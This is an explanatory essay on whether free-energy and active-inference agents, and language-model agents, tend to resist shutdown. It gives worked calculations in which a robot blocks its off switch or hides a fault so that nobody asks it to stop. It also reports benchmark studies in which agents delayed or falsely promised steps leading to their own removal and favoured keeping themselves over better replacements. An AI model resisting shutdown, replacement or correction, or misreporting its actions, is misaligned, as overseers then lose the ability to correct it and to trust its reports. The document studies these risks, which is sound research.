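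"Sentience" in the paper's title means being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker condition than having feelings. Losing a rally did not deprive the cells of nutrients, so their survival was not at stake in the game.

### What tips an agent towards surviving or hiding

Whether avoiding surprise favours skilled action or idleness depends first on how much disorder the world produces by itself. For example, an agent might be either in its normal condition or knocked out of it. In a quiet world, doing nothing keeps it normal 99 per cent of the time, and its states have an entropy of 0.06 nats. In a rough world, doing nothing keeps it normal only 60 per cent of the time, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. If skilled action would keep it normal 90 per cent of the time in either world, with an entropy of 0.33 nats, then avoiding surprise favours skilled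 action in the rough world and idleness in the quiet one.

None of these figures measures harm. Fireballs and falls are both dangerous and disruptive, so an agent that avoids disruption also avoids the danger. But a slow leak or a smoothly draining battery may cause little surprise until the machine stops.

The agent's history also matters because it determines which states count as normal. Berseth and colleagues showed this by filling the Tetris agent's record with chosen boards before play began. The agent then tried to build those patterns, including a checkerboard, even though doing so doesn't win at Tetris. Starting the humanoid's record with eight examples of walking, alongside a reward for walking, helped it learn faster and fall less. An engineer could similarly give a robot something close to a survival preference by filling its record with readings from a healthy, charged machine.

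The Tetris agent's model was reset at the start of every episode, while a working robot may have only one episode, lasting years. Berseth and colleagues describe estimating and minimizing surprise over such long periods as an unsolved problem.

An agent's behavior also depends heavily on whether it can control what reaches its senses. Friston and others have argued that keeping sensory entropy low also keeps the entropy of the hidden world low. Rhinehart and colleagues object that the proof requires a smooth one-to-one match between sensations and states of the world, which doesn't hold for anything outside the agent's view. The Tetris agent always saw the whole board, so it could lower its surprise only by changing the board or ending the game. In the two-room world, the agent could walk away from the particles, and a robot could turn its camera to the wall. The cultured neurons could not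 disconnect their electrodes, so hitting the ball was the only way the experiment gave them to avoid the four seconds of noise.

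## Shutdown, language models and proposals for safe design

None of the agents in these experiments faced a person who wanted to switch it off. The planning formula gives an answer for that case only after someone has specified the agent's preferences.

### The cost of being switched off

Suppose a person is about to turn off an active-inference robot, and the robot can either allow this or block the switch. Either action is certain to succeed, and the robot always knows whether it is on. Each plan's expected free energy is then −ln p*, where p* is the probability that the robot's preferences assign to that plan's outcome. The table gives these values in nats, and lower is better.

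| Preference for "off" | Letting the person do it | Blocking the switch | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 | Blocks the switch |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | Blocks the switch |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Has no reason to choose either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | Lets the person do it, and would also switch itself off unasked |

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) write in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* that preferences define the "kind of thing I am". A designer who took this literally might copy a robot's preferences from the logs of working robots. Those logs would almost never record the "off" state, because a robot writes no log while it is off. The new robot would therefore end up in the top row of the table, although nobody had decided that it should resist shutdown.

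These agents try to match the probabilities of outcomes to their preferences, so a preference of 0.5 isn't neutral. An attempt to block the switch that works half the time would score zero and beat both plans in the table.

The robot may have other reasons to stay on. Suppose it assigns a preference of 0.9 to its task being finished and 0.1 to its being unfinished, and will finish with probability 0.8 if it keeps running. Being switched off leaves the task unfinished, which adds 2.30 nats, while staying on adds 0.04. If the preference for "off" is 0.5, the totals are 3.0 nats for being switched off and 0.7 for staying on, so the robot blocks the switch. AI safety researchers call such a motive instrumental, because staying on is only a means to something else. The designer could outweigh the task by raising the preference for "off" above about 0.91, but the robot would then turn itself off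 as soon as it started.

The preference therefore has to depend on whether anyone has asked the robot to shut down. Suppose the robot prefers to be off with probability 0.999 after a request, and on with probability 0.999 otherwise. After a request, complying scores 2.3 nats and blocking scores 7.0. Lower scores are better, so the robot complies. But if nobody asks, its score is only 0.05. Unless its preferences also cover how often people ask, it has a reason to prevent requests, for example by hiding a fault.

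All of this assumes that the robot's model contains an outcome called "off". A robot that observes nothing once it is off has no observation to score, and the formula is silent until the designer supplies a rule. The choice of rule can reverse the robot's behaviour:

- The designer could count the missing steps as zero. A robot that expects 0.04 nats of risk per step would run up about 4 nats over 100 steps, so it would do better to switch itself off at once, much as the surprise-avoiding agents in Doom learned to end their games early. A curious robot that also expected 0.1 nats of novelty per step would have a total of about −6 and would resist.
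- The robot's model could skip to the first reading after a restart. A temporary shutdown would then cost nothing, but a permanent one would still have no score.
- The designer could add "no reading" to the list of possible observations and give it a preferred probability, which leads back to the table.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that an agent's destruction matters to its motivation only if the agent associates it with a high cost or a low reward. He suggests that bodily set points could supply that cost if the regulated variables go far out of range before the system is destroyed. This happens in starvation, but an off switch can stop the system while those variables are still in range, for example when the battery is at 80 per cent.

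### Whether language models avoid surprise

Training a language model lowers its average surprise at text. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.05, its surprise is 3.0 nats. Training might raise the probability to 0.2, which would cut the surprise to 1.6 nats. In ordinary training the text already exists, so the model can improve only by predicting it better. The model can't make the next sentence easier to predict, and training doesn't reward attempts to do so. Ordinary training therefore includes the learning part of active inference but not the action part.

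In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) treat the difference between organisms and generative AI as fundamental. Generative AI learns passively, while organisms learn their generative models by controlling the interactions that keep them alive, so their models have to capture the effects of the organism's own actions. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents with a closed loop of perception and action from "offline" AI systems.

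Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think the gap is a matter of degree. A model's outputs already affect the world, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them and feed them to other software. The models of 2023 mostly lacked a fast way to perceive the results, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year. They list three ways to close this feedback loop, from loosest to tightest. A model's published text could enter the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune models on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. They predict that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to change the world to fit their predictions.

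The loosest feedback loop, in which one model's output becomes training data for the next, could lower surprise without any drive to do so. If the web fills with text from one model, its successor will predict that text easily, even though neither model generates text for that purpose. Models now also work as agents that call tools and read the results, so their actions affect their later inputs within a single task. But developers generally train these agents to complete tasks, and rewarding an agent for fixing a program gives it no incentive to prefer predictable error messages.

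In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. One can describe two coupled pendulums as inferring each other's hidden states, but this is mere active inference because neither can change its relation to its surroundings. Adaptive active inference requires a system to select actions that minimize the free energy it expects. A language-model agent selects actions, but nothing in text prediction makes it select them to minimize expected free energy.

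Language models are only partly self-evidencing. Training fits the model to its evidence, but the model does not act to gather more evidence in its own favour. If a model did begin to do so, it would seek predictable text, which is different from seeking to keep running. Kiefer imagines a powerful text predictor that commandeers resources so that it receives only easily predictable inputs, and jokingly calls this active inference. This would be a language model's version of the dark room. The model would need to protect its computers only if its objective also counted the text it would no longer receive after being shut down.

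### Two measurements of self-preservation

Language models sometimes act to keep themselves running. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves a tool-using agent to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent must report a safety incident involving its own dose checks, knowing that the report will lead to its removal. The researchers count any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the motive. Another language model judges the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules check its tool-use record for the necessary step.

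Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those cases the agent never took the step. Rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 35 per cent of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and didn't, and open refusal was not the main problem.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in 12 of the scenarios. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. The agent cited its own fate in 3 per cent of all episodes, down from 10, while the share in which it cited its task stayed at 12 per cent. Assuring the agent that the work would continue without it roughly halved the task cases and left the others unchanged.

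They also built pairs of scenarios that differ only in who is left worse off by a decision. The table gives the share of episodes with self-preserving behaviour.

| What the agent has to do | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | Detector will monitor the agent: 21% | Detector will monitor another agent or an employee: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to its deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
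| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Memory holds the only copy of a clinic's notes: 54% | Memory holds no such notes: 10% |
| Mark which services should survive a cost cut | An ordinary tool would go: 64% | The agent would go: 51% |

In the top two rows, agents behaved worse when they had something of their own to lose. In the clinic case, they were mostly protecting other people's data. The difference in the last row is not statistically significant, but it shows that the same behaviour can appear when the agent's own survival is not at stake.

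The headline figure depends partly on what counts as delay. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, and it handed the decision back to the person in 43 per cent of its cases. The study counts this against the agent because the person had already delegated the decision, but many people would want an agent to ask.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for inconsistency instead. In each of 1,000 scenarios, they showed the model test scores for an AI system in use and a slightly better replacement. The model decided whether to make the switch twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it chose both to keep the current system when in that role and to install the replacement when in the other.

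Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5 per cent, and a version of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning had the highest, at 77.7 per cent. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which left room to argue about the drawbacks of switching. Reasoning reduced the bias. One Qwen model had a rate of 76.6 per cent in its ordinary version and 33.2 per cent in its reasoning version. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered those rates to 67.9 and 16.7 per cent.

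A model playing the replacement is not yet in use, so it has no operation to preserve. A model that argued for whichever side it was given could get a high score. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by also asking the models to judge as outsiders. The models' decisions as the replacement mostly matched their decisions as outsiders, but the most biased models' decisions as the system in use did not. Resistance to being replaced therefore seems to cause most of the inconsistency. A model can also have a low rate because it gives way too easily. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including weaker ones.

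### Free energy, instrumental reasoning or imitation

Neither study was designed to test free energy, though it can be made to fit some of the results. Deletion is further from a model's usual condition than a restricted mode is, and a competitor is further from it than a fine-tuned successor. But this explanation requires inferring the models' preferences from the same behaviour it is meant to explain, which is Thornton's dilemma again. All these models learned by lowering their surprise at text, so that shared objective cannot explain why their rates in SURVAIVAL differ by a factor of 16. Claude Haiku 5.5 has one of the highest rates and Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, has one of the lowest.

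Instrumental reasoning explains the task-related cases well. An agent that resists shutdown because its work would stop should resist less when someone else can do the work, and these agents did. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the incentive to instrumental reasoning, citing a proof that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when shutdown cuts off every other outcome.

Imitation may explain some of the rest. Human writing is full of people defending their jobs and characters pleading for their lives, and a model trained on it could play such a part without having a goal that requires survival. It might also learn to favour its own developer's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 per cent of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, though Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from training text or deliberate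 tuning. In SURVAIVAL, one Qwen model's written reasoning kept returning to its assigned goal, which Zhang and colleagues think looks more like playing a role than protecting itself. If models were simply imitating melodrama, however, exaggerating the consequences into a disaster should have increased self-preservation, but it slightly reduced it.

Instrumental reasoning and imitation together explain more than free energy does, and free energy has so far yielded no prediction here that they don't. An experiment could distinguish the free-energy explanation from the instrumental one by offering an agent a choice between shutdown and a long future of reading random characters. An agent that wanted predictable input should resist shutdown less as the text became noisier, while an agent with an instrumental motive should care about the noise only if it interfered with the task.

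### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers have nearly the opposite complaint, that today's AI has nothing at stake. Anyone can copy a program to another computer, so it can survive the failure of one machine. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) calls this "immortal" computation. In mortal computation, the program is inseparable from the hardware that runs it, and what the system has learned disappears when the hardware fails.

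Part of their case is about energy. In a conventional computer, moving data between memory and processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic, and hardware that computed inside its own memory would avoid most of that. They also argue that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to persisting in an environment that could end the agent's existence. In their account, creatures with a finite existence are motivated to replicate and to act in ways that help them endure.

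That specification is alarming for anyone who wants to be able to turn machines off. Mortal hardware would at least prevent an agent from escaping by copying itself to another server, but it would also make scrapping a machine irreversible. The SURVAIVAL agents blocked permanent deletion with no backup twice as often as they blocked restriction. Those agents were language models, and a mortal machine might react differently, but the result suggests that being able to save and restore a system is a safety feature.

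Kiefer builds on mortal computation to argue that digital agents cannot truly want anything. A digital computer works by suppressing the random fluctuations of its parts, whereas a living thing draws its activity from them. He compares a computer to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire would burn just as well in any other shape. An agent without real desires may appear to share human values, but he thinks we could not trust it to behave well in new situations. "Deep" alignment, in which a machine actually values things, would require hardware whose physical fluctuations directly carry its beliefs and desires.

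He accepts that machines with real motives raise concerns about self-interest, but he argues that the essence of agency is openness to change, not self-preservation at all costs. In his account, life as such "wants" free movement, measured as entropy, and he compares rigidly maintaining one local structure to cancer. On this view, a mature agent could let go of its present form.

This reply is not as strong as it needs to be. Kiefer grants that much of what living things do serves to maintain their particular forms, and most animals that share the architecture he recommends will fight for their lives. By his own account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, and agreement on any specific value depends on further things such as culture and learning history. He advises great caution in building complex synthetic life. His argument about digital systems is more about what their behaviour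 means than about how they will behave. An agent that falsifies a report to avoid deletion does the same damage whether or not it really wants to survive.

Kiverstein and colleagues want artificial agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. They look to self-sustaining patterns of movement and sensing, something like habits, because robots with a metabolism are hard to build. If an agent generates its own values, neither its designers nor anyone else chooses the probability it gives to "off" in the shutdown calculation. In the more modest design from *Interoceptive machine framework*, the designer also sets how much weight the penalty for leaving a preferred range has relative to the task reward, and could lower that weight when someone asks the robot to stop.

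### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make the fullest case that vulnerable machines would be safer. They propose agents whose sensors, motors and decision-making can all be damaged, and which, unless they act, drift towards states they cannot leave. To last, such an agent has to keep its options open, which they formalize as empowerment. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so over a long enough period the agent benefits from keeping others in good condition. Because an agent learns the limits of its "self" from what it can reliably predict and control, it may also come to treat dependable partners as part of itself.

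They cite two simulations in support. In one, an agent that sought varied futures gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move about more. In the other, both agents had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's needs; being able to observe the partner's condition was not enough. This is good evidence that a designer can build in care, but it is evidence against the hope that vulnerability alone will produce it.

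Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They suggest that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. They also expect an agent to be cautious about drastic actions once it has learned what cannot be undone.

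The last argument also gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown. The paper defines a terminal state from the agent's point of view, as one where its capacity to act falls to zero, even if someone outside could restore parts of it. An off switch therefore leads to a terminal state, even if an engineer could restart the machine later, and an agent that had learned to avoid irreversible events would have the strongest reason to avoid this one. The argument from shared interests also depends on the agent needing people, and a machine that could obtain its own power and repairs would need them less.

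### Agents that share a model

In their 2022 white paper, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues place their hopes in communication. They give the example of six friends feeling their way round a dark room. One finds a trunk, another a leg and another a tail, and by talking they quickly conclude that they are in a room with an elephant. They can do this because they share a model in which trunks, legs and tails belong together. Friston and his colleagues expect networks of people and machines to pool evidence in the same way. They argue that agents will come to share parts of their models, "so that I can predict you and you can predict me", because maximizing model evidence means making the world as predictable as possible.

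An agent can predict a person accurately without acting in that person's interest. Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to its owner switching it off tonight, which leaves it with 0.69 nats of uncertainty. It could reduce this to zero by learning the owner's routine or by locking the owner out of the room. Rhinehart and colleagues raised a similar concern based on their experiments, warning that agents that reduce uncertainty might learn to trap one another.

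Friston and colleagues recognize that shared prediction can go wrong. They want to avoid networks that eliminate diversity of opinion or settle into predator-prey relationships, and they write that narrowly technical means cannot resolve the dangers of bias and abuse of power. They rely on agents being able to take one another's perspective, on social policy and regulation, and on explicit generative models that people can query and examine afterwards.

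The proposal to make models explicit would help most with shutdown. If an agent were built from tables of preferences, an inspector could look up the probability it gives to "off" before anyone turned it on, and check how that probability changes after a request to stop. A language model has no such table, so Zhang and colleagues had to run thousands of episodes to estimate how their agents would behave.
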